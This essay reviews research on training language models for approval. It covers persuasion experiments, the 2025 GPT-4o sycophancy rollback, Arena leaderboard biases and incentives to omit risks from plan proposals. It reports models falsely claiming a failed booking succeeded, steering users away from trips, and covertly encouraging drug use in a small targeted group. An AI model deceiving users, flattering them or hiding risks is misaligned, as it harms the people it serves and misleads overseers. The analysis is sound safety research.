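In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, who each chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write like the winner. In the variant reported below, which usually won more often, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

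El and Zou used GPT-4o to look for problems in the results. The gain in the table is the trained model's win rate against its original version, minus 50%.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
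| Elections, Llama | +4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The problems were usually small additions, which the models made despite instructions to stay truthful. One trained model praised a watch case for its soft silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. In another case, a news article reported at least 78 deaths, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

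El and Zou report most of these changes as relative increases, which makes them look larger. The abstract gives a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing for Llama's change from 2.3% to 2.6%. In two of the three runs of this check, the share was 2.54% both before and after training. The abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3% sales gain that came from the other training method. The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation is much better supported, since the share nearly tripled and the results barely varied between runs. But Llama's disinformation fell on the same task.

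Unless the check missed most of the misrepresentations, false claims explain little of the sales gain. Even if every additional one it found had turned a certain loss into a certain win, together they would account for about 0.3 of Llama's 5.9 points. As in the political study, the falsehoods seem to be more a by-product of livelier, more specific writing than the main source of its appeal.

The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar characteristics instead of a biography. Misrepresentation still increased by 18.0% and populist rhetoric by 19.3%, both in relative terms. Disinformation in the election task didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

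### Training on users' approval

Earlier work had come closer to ordinary training on approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Its main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe.

In one task, a user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Lang and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of hidden failure.

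Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini read the training conversations and remove those it considered harmful, including the false confirmations. The model being trained stopped claiming success, but the reward still favoured any reply that avoided mentioning the error, so the model began to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

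In another task, users described personal problems to a chatbot therapist. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The model learned to identify this group from users' background information and gave harmful encouragement almost only to them. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. An average approval rate, or a check on a random sample of conversations, could easily miss harm to such a small group.

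This kind of targeting requires information about the evaluator. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its output, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Chatbot users reveal a great deal about themselves, so a model trained on their feedback has more to exploit.

### Lone advocates and debaters

If persuasion training is harmful because nobody contradicts the model, an opponent might help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested this with difficult questions from QuALITY, the collection of reading questions that Wen and colleagues used. In the debates, two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model defended different answers. In the alternative, called consultancy, a single model defended an assigned answer,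 which was right half the time. The models could read the whole story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the arguments and any quotations in them.

Debate training and lone-advocate training both used the judge's confidence as the reward, without rewarding the truth. Debate training still raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training the lone advocate made it more convincing, and the judge accepted its position about half of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

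These figures allow a rough estimate of the false-approval rate. The judge's accuracy with a lone advocate averaged 68%. If it stayed there throughout, approval rose from about 54% to 68% for right answers and from about 18% to 32% for wrong ones, and the gap between them stayed at 36 points. The advocate would then have become more convincing by the same amount whether it was right or wrong. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, by contrast, the judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

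After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The lone advocate seemed to quote fewer, though the change was barely statistically significant, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. A debater's unsupported assertion looks weak next to an opponent's quotation, but a lone advocate has no opponent to be compared with.

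The debaters' rebuttals seem to have mattered less. The judge was just as accurate after debates with only one round of speeches, in which neither side could respond to the other. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge two lone advocates' speeches side by side, one for each answer. Accuracy averaged 75%, close to the 77% for debate and well above the 68% for one advocate. Most of the advantage therefore comes from seeing the case for both answers. But accuracy with the paired advocates didn't improve as their training continued, so training against an opponent also seems to have made a difference.

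The evidence for debate remains limited. This experiment tested one kind of task, and the judge was disadvantaged by lacking information rather than ability. Arnesen and colleagues describe the wider record as mixed. Several earlier experiments with human debaters found no benefit, and another group found that debate between models helped with reading questions but not with other kinds of tasks.

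### What a fixed conclusion leaves open

A design that openly rewards persuasion fixes the share of right answers in advance. Arnesen and colleagues assigned their lone advocate its answers, half of them right, so training could not change that share.

Developers who train a general assistant usually instead reward answers that an evaluator judges correct. The model chooses its answer, so it can gain approval both by solving more problems and by making its mistakes more convincing. An experiment that rules out one of these can't measure how often a model would do it.

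The courtroom result therefore shows that a model can quickly learn to fabricate when fabrication is rewarded and nobody checks, even if it is instructed to be honest. It doesn't show that training on judged correctness multiplies fabrications by six. Arnesen and colleagues call consultancy a worst case of RLHF, and the description also fits the prosecutor. Wen and colleagues' reading experiment accidentally came close to this worst case because of the missing text.

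In the user-feedback experiment, harmful behaviour was concentrated where honest behaviour couldn't earn the reward. In the booking task, the tool had failed, so the model couldn't earn a thumbs-up by making the booking. Good advice reliably pleased 98% of users in the therapy task, and the model gave them good advice.

Some developers will reward persuasion openly. A company that trains a sales agent on completed sales, for example, is using the first design, so these experiments are direct evidence about its case.

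### What a simulated evaluator can stand for

Except for the political study, all of these experiments trained models against simulated evaluators. This is realistic in one respect, because ordinary RLHF also trains against a model of human judgment. Such experiments can show which behaviours an evaluator with a given weakness would reward, and whether models learn them. They can't show how common the weakness is among people. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful encouragement. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to target such users even when they are only 2% of the total, but it doesn't measure how many real users behave this way.

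Simulated evaluators can also miss errors that people would notice. Few human jurors, for example, would accept a surveillance video as evidence in a Victorian theft case. A model trained to persuade people might have to invent more plausible evidence, or inventing evidence might not work. People can look things up, remember being misled and stop using a product.

El and Zou made the most direct comparison between simulated and real audiences. They asked people to choose between sales pitches from the original and the trained Llama model, and the trained model won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. It also won about 56% of the time with simulated customers. This suggests that a simulated audience can predict what people prefer, at least for short product descriptions. But the comparison covers only one model and one task. Nobody tested whether people would notice the misrepresentations, so the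 false-approval rate among real customers is unknown.

Arguments that persuade one evaluator may also fail to persuade another. Arnesen and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o, judge the same debaters and advocates at different stages of training. The two judges' verdicts had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the lone advocates, which suggests that the advocates had partly learned the quirks of the judge they trained against.

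In some future uses, the evaluator will be an AI system. El and Zou describe marketplaces in which one model sells and another buys on a person's behalf, so a simulated customer closely resembles the real one. A buyer might get some protection by using a model that the seller hasn't trained against, though this should work better against quirks of style than against invented facts. When Wei and colleagues replaced the juror with a model from another company, DeepSeek, the trade-off between persuasiveness and misaligned strategies looked much the same.

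## What deployed systems show

Unlike ratings from simulated evaluators, ratings of commercial AI systems come from real people with real questions. But several things usually change between releases, and hardly anyone checks whether the outputs people approved were right.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On Sunday 27 April the company responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

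In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, dated 29 April, OpenAI attributed the failure to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail about the training. The company trains ChatGPT's models on a mixture of rewards, including rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations.

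Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the harm may have come only from their combination. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company words this cautiously ("early assessment", "may have played a part") and published no measurements for the separate changes.

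The standard evaluations before release looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gave it to a small share of them and compared their reactions. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the release tests measured. OpenAI relied on the evaluation and A/B test results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

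The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because the update had been trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI's A/B tests also count, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. An update trained to earn approval should earn more of it, whether or not its answers are better. The testers were the more independent check because they asked whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

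Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was the testers' judgment. It also planned an optional trial phase for some releases. In its April account, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could help with advice that people come to regret. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and a user who never discovers an error may stay satisfied.

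The episode is good evidence that a model optimised partly for user approval can pass a company's tests and still behave in ways the company doesn't want. It is weaker evidence about correctness, because OpenAI didn't report how often the updated model was right, and much of the behaviour it described, such as reinforcing negative emotions, can't easily be scored as correct or incorrect. The problem also became obvious within days, whereas the people in Wen and colleagues' experiment went on approving wrong answers they had time to check.

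### Ratings from users and from annotators

Hired annotators and users give approval under different conditions. The contractors who ranked outputs for InstructGPT followed instructions and compared several answers to the same prompt. ChatGPT users usually see one answer, have no guidelines for rating it and can choose not to rate it. A thumbs-up therefore doesn't show whether the user would have preferred another answer, and users who rate answers may differ from those who don't.

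Users also have a stake in the answer. Someone who asks whether to resign may enjoy encouragement and rate the answer immediately, months before learning whether resigning was a mistake. An annotator reading the same conversation has no such stake, which may be why Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims far less than Chatbot Arena's voters did.

In other cases the user is the better judge. A programmer who runs the suggested code knows whether it worked, while an annotator may only have read it. OpenAI still considers user ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-down after a failed program should probably carry a very different weight from a thumbs-up after a compliment, but a reward that just adds up the ratings gives them the same weight.

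### Length and formatting in public votes

Chatbot Arena makes users' preferences public by ranking models on its visitors' votes. The ranking uses the same formula as InstructGPT's reward model, except that each model has one score for all its answers. In August 2024 the group that ran the site added terms for style, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. In simplified form:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B) + γ × z)))

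Here s is a model's score after the correction, z is the difference between the two answers in a style feature, and γ is the weight voters give to that feature. The four features LMSYS used were length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. It divided each difference by the two answers' combined total for that feature, so that 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one, and then put the features on a common scale.

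Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins about 56% of the time, while an answer one standard deviation higher in lists wins less than 51% of the time. Without length in the formula, the weight for lists rises to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists.

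An advantage of that size has a modest effect on any one vote but a large effect on a model's rank when many models score close together. The table shows selected models' overall ranks, where ties are common.

| Model | No correction | Length corrected | Formatting corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
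| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the rankings partly because of how their answers looked. The leader stayed first, so style was far from the whole explanation for the rankings. LMSYS lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but with both corrections it stayed sixth overall and gained only one place on hard prompts.

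These weights don't separate padding from substance. A longer answer may win because it explains its reasoning, and correcting for length then removes part of a real advantage. LMSYS acknowledges this and calls the analysis observational. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to vary an answer's length while keeping its content the same, which is closer to what controlled studies of raters do.

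*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025 by the same site, by then renamed LMArena and now called Arena, added tone and emojis to the analysis. A language model classified the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers beat negative ones but lost to every other tone, even very negative. Arena explains the success of very negative answers by requests such as "Roast me". These win rates don't adjust for which model wrote the answer. Once the formula accounted for the models and for formatting, a very positive tone had a weight of only 0.029, against 0.238 for length, and emojis had almost no weight.

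### Meta's tuned entry

That analysis came out in the same month as a dispute over Llama 4, a family of open models from Meta. An entry called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" had reached second place on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The version Meta released to the public lacked the entry's expressive, emoji-filled style.

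In a statement, LMArena criticised Meta for not making clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The software developer Simon Willison reproduced the statement on his blog and dates it to 8 April (Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests. The Decoder (2025) found that the entry's answers in these contests were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

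Meta had a partial defence. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry as experimental. Meta described the entry as a version optimised for chat, one of many variants it was trying out. But it hadn't made clear that the score didn't belong to the model people could download. LMArena ranked the released version below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as AiNews reported.

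The two versions make a better comparison than most because they belong to the same family and Meta had tuned one of them for conversation. The large gap in rank suggests that a developer can greatly increase public approval through tuning. Correcting for style and sentiment lowered the entry's rank, so part of the gain came from presentation, although the much-discussed emojis probably contributed little. The rankings don't show whether the entry made more mistakes than the released version, or whether voters missed more of them. Meta may also have changed more than the style.

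LMArena tightened its policies after the dispute. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 it has marked the score of any model first tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. Developers can still enter several variants under codenames, and Arena's *FAQ* presents this as a way for the public to influence which ones go forward. A developer who releases the variant with the most votes is doing best-of-n selection on human approval, choosing among whole models rather than single answers. Such selection can favour convincing errors even if no variant was trained on votes.

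### Votes and factual accuracy in 2026

Arena still corrects for style, and publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the correction. It keeps changing its corrections as new biases turn up. In August 2025 it made the uncorrected ranking the default for search, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 it corrected a new kind of contest for voters' preference for the answer on the left, and for the advantage models had when earlier answers in the conversation came from the same company's models. Scale AI's competing leaderboard also corrects for style (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025).

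On 14 July 2026 Arena began to measure correctness more directly with a factuality ranking. It sampled about 130,000 text contests and 40,000 search contests and extracted more than 2 million claims that could be checked on the web. AI agents with search tools estimated the probability that each claim was true, and the answer with the higher average won the contest on factuality. About 87% of the claims in text contests were true. Answers averaged five claims each, so there were roughly two false claims in every three answers.

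Human preference and factuality were only weakly positively correlated across models. Most of the models that people liked best fell in the ranking as factuality received more weight. OpenAI's and xAI's models generally rose or held steady, Anthropic's and Google's held steady or fell, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Preference scores had risen over time for nearly every developer, but only OpenAI's flagship models had also become steadily more factual.

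This is the closest public data come to the pattern in question, in which approval rises while factual accuracy often does not change. However, the most preferred models fall partly because of a statistical artefact. Suppose the correlation between the two scores is 0.2 and a model is two standard deviations above average in preference. Its expected factuality is then only 0.4 standard deviations above average, so it will usually fall as factuality is given more weight. The most factual models would also fall if preference were given more weight. The trends over time are more informative, but voters may also have come to prefer newer models because they write better programs or follow instructions more closely, which a check of factual claims largely does not measure.

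The measure also scores an answer with no checkable claims as equal to one whose claims are mostly true and better than one whose claims are mostly false. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) acknowledges that the easiest way to avoid false claims is to make none, and gives this as a reason not to rank on factuality alone. Factuality counts for 25% of the combined score, which Arena considers enough to keep inaccurate models from scoring high while still respecting human preference. The correction is off by default, so visitors first see a ranking based on preference.

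To measure false approval, one would need to know how often voters chose an answer despite a false claim that mattered to their question, and whether this became more common after a particular kind of training. A correlation between models' overall scores doesn't show either. Votes may also be gaining influence over how developers judge their models. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena launched rankings by reward models based on millions of users' preferences on 30 July 2026, two weeks after the factuality ranking showed that those preferences follow factual accuracy only loosely.

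### Calibration before and after post-training

Outsiders who compare two released models can rarely attribute a difference to training on approval, because the developer may also have changed the data, model size and instructions. Comparing one model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, removes some of these differences. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report made this comparison in 2023 for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the questions where its confidence is 80%. On multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and clearly less so afterwards.

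This could happen because of how the RLHF reward is defined. Training that fully maximises that reward multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β). Suppose that on a certain kind of question a model gives A a probability of 70%, and A is right 70% of the time. If the reward model scores A one point higher than B because A sounds more plausible, and β is 0.5, the probability the model gives A rises to about 95%, although A is still right only 70% of the time.

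However, a perfect evaluator could have a similar effect. Suppose A is the right answer to 70% of a set of questions and B to the other 30%, and a model can't tell which questions are which. If it chooses A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answers 58% of them correctly (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Choosing A every time raises this to 70%, so a reward for correct answers alone pushes the probability the model gives A towards 100%. Worse calibration after post-training is therefore not a sign that evaluators approved wrong answers. The GPT-4 result also concerns the probabilities the model assigned to the options, which ChatGPT's users don't normally see. It can't be assumed to hold for the models of 2026, which developers train with different mixtures of human judgments and automatic checks.

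## What changes when the judged text is a risk disclosure

When a model answers a question, being right usually helps it win approval, at least from a competent evaluator. Accurately disclosing a risk can make approval less likely. In the earlier example of the hospital's patient records, the transfer has a one in fifty chance of failing halfway. If the AI system that proposes the plan states this risk, it gives the manager a reason to reject the plan, but the manager may never think of the risk if the system leaves it out.

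Training on approval can favour incomplete disclosures even when evaluators never accept a false statement. Suppose the manager checks every sentence and rejects any proposal that contains an error. The proposer then has a strong incentive to make each sentence true, but also an incentive to write fewer sentences about risk.

### Why disclosures are harder to check than answers

An evaluator can look up a claim they doubt, but an omitted risk leaves no sentence to check, so the manager has to know enough about moving databases to notice that something is missing. The user in Lang and colleagues' example had a similar problem with a log that contained no message about an installation.

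Evidence about the risk may also arrive only after someone has carried out the plan, and even then it may be weak. The transfer will succeed 49 times out of 50, and after a success the proposal that omitted the risk looks no worse than one that stated it. Suppose the proposer had put the chance of failure at one in 500 instead of the true one in 50. If the hospital made 100 such transfers, there would still be a 13% chance that all of them succeeded at the true rate, so a perfect record wouldn't settle which figure was right. If the manager rejects the plan, nobody learns anything about the risk. Some harms, such as an unnoticed leak of records, may never be discovered.

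This makes the false-approval rate harder to measure for disclosures than for answers. Researchers need experts who examine the plan beforehand, simulations in which the risk is known, or many similar plans, because they can't rely on the outcome of a single plan.

The wording of a risk disclosure can also lower approval. Risks are uncertain, so an honest disclosure tends to contain words like "may" and "could". The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study gave cautious outputs the lowest quality scores, and the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested penalised hedges heavily. If evaluators of plans have similar habits, an honest disclosure loses approval for both the risk and the wording. Giving a number might help, since "one transfer in fifty fails" expresses uncertainty about the outcome in a confident tone. But the proposer often won't know the number, and inventing one would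 introduce a new error.

### Four ways to look safer without being safer

A proposer can make a plan look safer in at least four ways that leave the plan itself unchanged.

| Method | What the hospital proposal might contain | Evaluators' habit that rewards it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Costs, staffing and a timetable, but nothing about a failed transfer | Judging only what is on the page |
| Vagueness | "As with any migration, some disruption is possible" | Accepting any mention of a risk as disclosure |
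| Understated probability | "The chance of failure is about one in five hundred" | Trusting a precise figure without asking where it came from |
| A long list of trivial risks | Thirty items, from slow printers to forgotten passwords, with the failed transfer somewhere in the middle | Rewarding visible caution |

Only the understated probability requires a false statement. The vague sentence would be true whether the chance of failure were one in fifty or one in two. Every item on the long list may also be true, and the list may even include the important risk. An evaluator who looks only for falsehoods will therefore miss three of the four.

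Preventing one kind of poor risk disclosure can encourage another. If evaluators reject proposals that never mention risk, a vague sentence is the easiest way to satisfy them. If they demand figures, the proposer can supply low ones. If they count the risks in each proposal, they will get long lists.

A long list of risks is easy to mistake for honesty because it looks like the opposite of concealment. Unless an AI judge told to favour proposals that take safety seriously also weighs how much each risk matters, it will probably score a proposal with thirty warnings above one with a single serious warning, and a model in training can produce warnings very easily.

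Language models can give excessive warnings. When Hosking and colleagues asked Llama 2 13B Chat how to make sloe gin, which is gin with berries and sugar in it, the model warned that making the drink might be illegal in some places and that some recipes might contain toxic ingredients, and it advised against trying without proper knowledge. That prompt included no hidden instruction about tone. When instructed to be assertive, the model began a recipe but recommended talking to a medical professional before consuming any alcohol. The example doesn't show that raters had rewarded such warnings, but evaluators looking for safety may prefer different answers from people who want a recipe.

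Visible caution can also reduce the number of usable proposals. In Hosking and colleagues' study, an instruction to sound cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. If a proposer refuses to plan the hospital's records transfer, it discloses none of the transfer's risks, and the hospital still has to move its records.

### A worked example of omission

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the incentive to omit a risk. Evaluators approve a plan with a plainly stated risk half of the time. If the proposer omits the risk and they don't notice, they approve the plan 80% of the time. If they catch the omission, they reject the plan, and the proposer also loses P points of reward, where an approval is worth one point. With k as the chance that they catch it,

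expected reward for omission = 0.8 × (1 − k) − P × k

Disclosure earns 0.5 on average, so omission pays when

k < (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 + P)

If rejection is the only penalty for a caught omission, omitting a risk earns a higher expected reward than disclosing it when evaluators catch fewer than 37.5% of omissions. Adding a one-point penalty lowers that threshold to 16.7%.

Now suppose that stricter evaluators approve only 20% of plans that disclose risks, and nothing else changes. Disclosure is rewarded less while omission is rewarded as much as before, so the thresholds double, to 75% and 33.3%. These evaluators therefore need to catch twice as many omissions to keep disclosure worthwhile.

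We have no measured value of k for risk disclosures. As a rough comparison, Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked factual errors at 0.57 times the experts' rate in cautious outputs, 0.21 in ordinary ones and 0.09 in assertive ones. The table shows whether omitting a risk would be advantageous if evaluators caught omissions at these rates.

| Approval of disclosed risks | Penalty (P) | Omission pays if k is below | k = 0.57 | k = 0.21 | k = 0.09 |
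|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.375 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | 1 | 0.167 | No | No | Yes |
| 20% | 0 | 0.75 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | 1 | 0.333 | No | Yes | Yes |

At the rate for assertive outputs, omission is the better choice in every row. Disclosure would be better only if the penalty exceeded 2.5 points with the original evaluators and 5.9 points with the stricter ones.

Factual errors are an imperfect stand-in for omitted risks, though. Omissions may be harder to catch, because the crowdworkers had a sentence they could look up. The ratios are also closer to upper limits on catch rates than to the catch rates themselves. But a hospital's technical staff would know more about their subject than the crowdworkers did about theirs. They might use a checklist of common failures, or notice that a rival proposal mentions a risk that this one doesn't. The true k could be well above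 or below the range in the table.

Penalties also lower the reward for honest disclosure when evaluators impose them by mistake, so a large penalty works only if such mistakes are rare. Suppose evaluators wrongly see an omission in 10% of the proposals that disclose everything, reject those plans and subtract one point. Honest disclosure then earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35 instead of 0.5, and omission earns more than disclosure unless evaluators catch at least 25% of real omissions, up from 16.7%.

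As a third option, the proposer could make the plan safer, for example by keeping the old servers running until the new ones have worked for a week. Suppose this removes the risk, so that evaluators approve the plan 80% of the time, but reduces the proposer's payoff by c, through effort or the loss of other qualities that evaluators value. Removing the risk then beats disclosing it if c is below 0.3 with the original evaluators and below 0.6 with the stricter ones. The main argument for being strict about risk is that it rewards safer plans in this way.

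But removing the risk beats hiding it only if

c < k × (0.8 + P)

The approval rate for disclosed risks doesn't appear in this condition. A proposer that can hide a risk will choose between hiding and removing it based on how often evaluators catch omissions and what they do when they catch one, however strictly they judge disclosed risks. With a penalty of one point and k at 0.09, the proposer will remove the risk only if it loses less than 0.16 points by doing so.

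### How sceptical evaluators can make silence costly

The example assumes that evaluators take silence about risks at face value. If they notice nothing wrong, they approve a plan 80% of the time, whether or not it hides a risk. Economists have studied what happens when people don't take silence at face value. If evaluators treated every plan without a stated risk as if it hid one, they would approve it no more than half of the time, and leaving out a risk would gain nothing even if they never caught an omission.

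Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains this with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can state an exact number, give a minimum or say nothing, but can't lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and earned more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude the box is empty. Sellers who expect this reasoning do best by stating the true number. Economists call the result unravelling, because silence becomes unprofitable first for sellers with the fullest boxes, then for those with the next fullest, and so on down to the worst.

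Grossman's buyers don't need any experience with the seller, because they only have to work out who would gain from keeping quiet. This would make disclosure reliable even when people are most exposed, dealing once with a seller they don't know.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a more general version for what he calls persuasion games, in which an interested party chooses what to show a decision-maker. The salesman in his model has several pieces of data about a product and may report them precisely or vaguely, but never falsely. Milgrom shows that the salesman can't gain by concealing anything relevant to the purchase. A salesman can always disclose everything, so he never accepts a lower valuation than full disclosure would bring. Since the buyer's valuations must be right on average and none are too low, none can be too high either.

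By the same reasoning, the buyer takes a vague report to mean the least favourable value that fits it. A manager who followed this rule would take "some disruption is possible" to mean the worst disruption those words allow, so the proposer would do better to be specific.

Milgrom also notes a possible outcome in which the buyer ignores the salesman's reports and the salesman reports nothing useful. He sets it aside because a sensible buyer would not ignore precise, relevant information. This outcome is easier to imagine for risk disclosures, because a manager who has read many lists of trivial warnings may stop reading them, and a proposer then gains little by writing a better one.

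### When silence stays ambiguous

These results depend on strong assumptions, several of which fail for an AI system's risk disclosure. Both models assume that false statements are impossible or that the buyer can easily expose them, so neither result protects a manager against a proposer who understates a probability. Milgrom also assumes that the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". But the hospital manager can't easily check that the proposer has listed every risk it found, even though the manager can check whether a backup exists.

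Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One of his two explanations is that investors can't be sure the manager has any information, so silence might mean bad news or no news. Managers then disclose news above a certain threshold and withhold the rest. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, also find that managers disclose only part of their information.

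Grossman's apples can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose that every number from zero to 100 is equally likely, that buyers pay for the number they expect, and that the seller has no way to prove that a box is uncounted. If u is the share of boxes that sellers haven't counted, they keep quiet about a counted box when it holds fewer apples than

100 × √u / (1 + √u)

If sellers haven't counted a quarter of the boxes, the threshold is about 33 apples. Half of the boxes whose sellers stay silent are then uncounted, with 50 apples on average, and half are poor boxes, with about 17 on average. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they pay for 33. Sellers of poor boxes therefore gain about 16 apples' worth on average, at the expense of sellers who haven't counted. Even when only 1% of boxes are uncounted, the threshold is 9 apples, so a little doubt about what sellers know lets those with the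 worst boxes conceal how few apples they have.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same problem for a seller who tests a product and occasionally gets an inconclusive result. If the test shows that the product is bad, the seller stays silent and passes for one whose test was inconclusive.

AI systems do overlook risks, so a manager who reads a proposal with no mention of a failed transfer can't tell whether the system missed the danger or deliberately left it out. Reducing this ambiguity may be more useful than telling evaluators to be suspicious. If the hospital requires every proposer to run a fixed set of checks and attach the results, "the system didn't look" is no longer a plausible explanation for a missing result. This doesn't help with risks that nobody thought to check for, which may include the most serious ones.

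Evaluators also have limited time. In a second version of his model, Milgrom lets the buyer take in only some of the salesman's data, and the salesman can then do best by reporting the most favourable items. The buyer assumes that the unreported items are no better than the worst one reported, so the salesman doesn't fool the buyer on average, but the buyer still decides with less information. A proposer that knows the manager will read only ten risks could choose the ten least worrying. The manager would then have less information too, and a manager who didn't allow for this selection would also think the plan safer than it is.

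Laboratory experiments can test whether people are sceptical enough of silence. For training, how evaluators actually respond to silence matters more than what they ought to conclude from it. If they readily approve proposals that don't mention risks, a reward model trained on their judgments will do the same, and the proposer will learn that it can leave risks out without losing approval.

Where statements can't be verified, Grossman suggests relying on something that can be, such as a warranty against failure. A car seller may be unable to prove that a car is well built but can promise to pay if it breaks down. A full warranty covers the buyer's whole loss, so the buyer no longer needs to know the car's quality. Anything less makes the buyer suspicious. Another of his examples is a lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss.

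For an AI proposer, the nearest equivalent is a loss of reward if the plan fails in a way it didn't disclose. This would address understated probabilities as well as omissions, because a system that claimed a risk of one in five hundred when the true risk was one in fifty would lose reward ten times as often as its claim implied. But someone has to carry out or simulate many plans first, and the failures have to be visible. Grossman assumes that the buyer doesn't affect the chance of failure, whereas the hospital's own staff might cause the transfer to fail. Taking reward away from a model also doesn't compensate the patients.

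### Strictness about risk and strictness about concealment

Company boards face a version of the problem in the worked example. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. If the chief executive shares information, the board gives better advice but also monitors more closely. An independent board is a tougher monitor, so the chief executive may tell it less. A board friendlier to management can therefore be the better choice.

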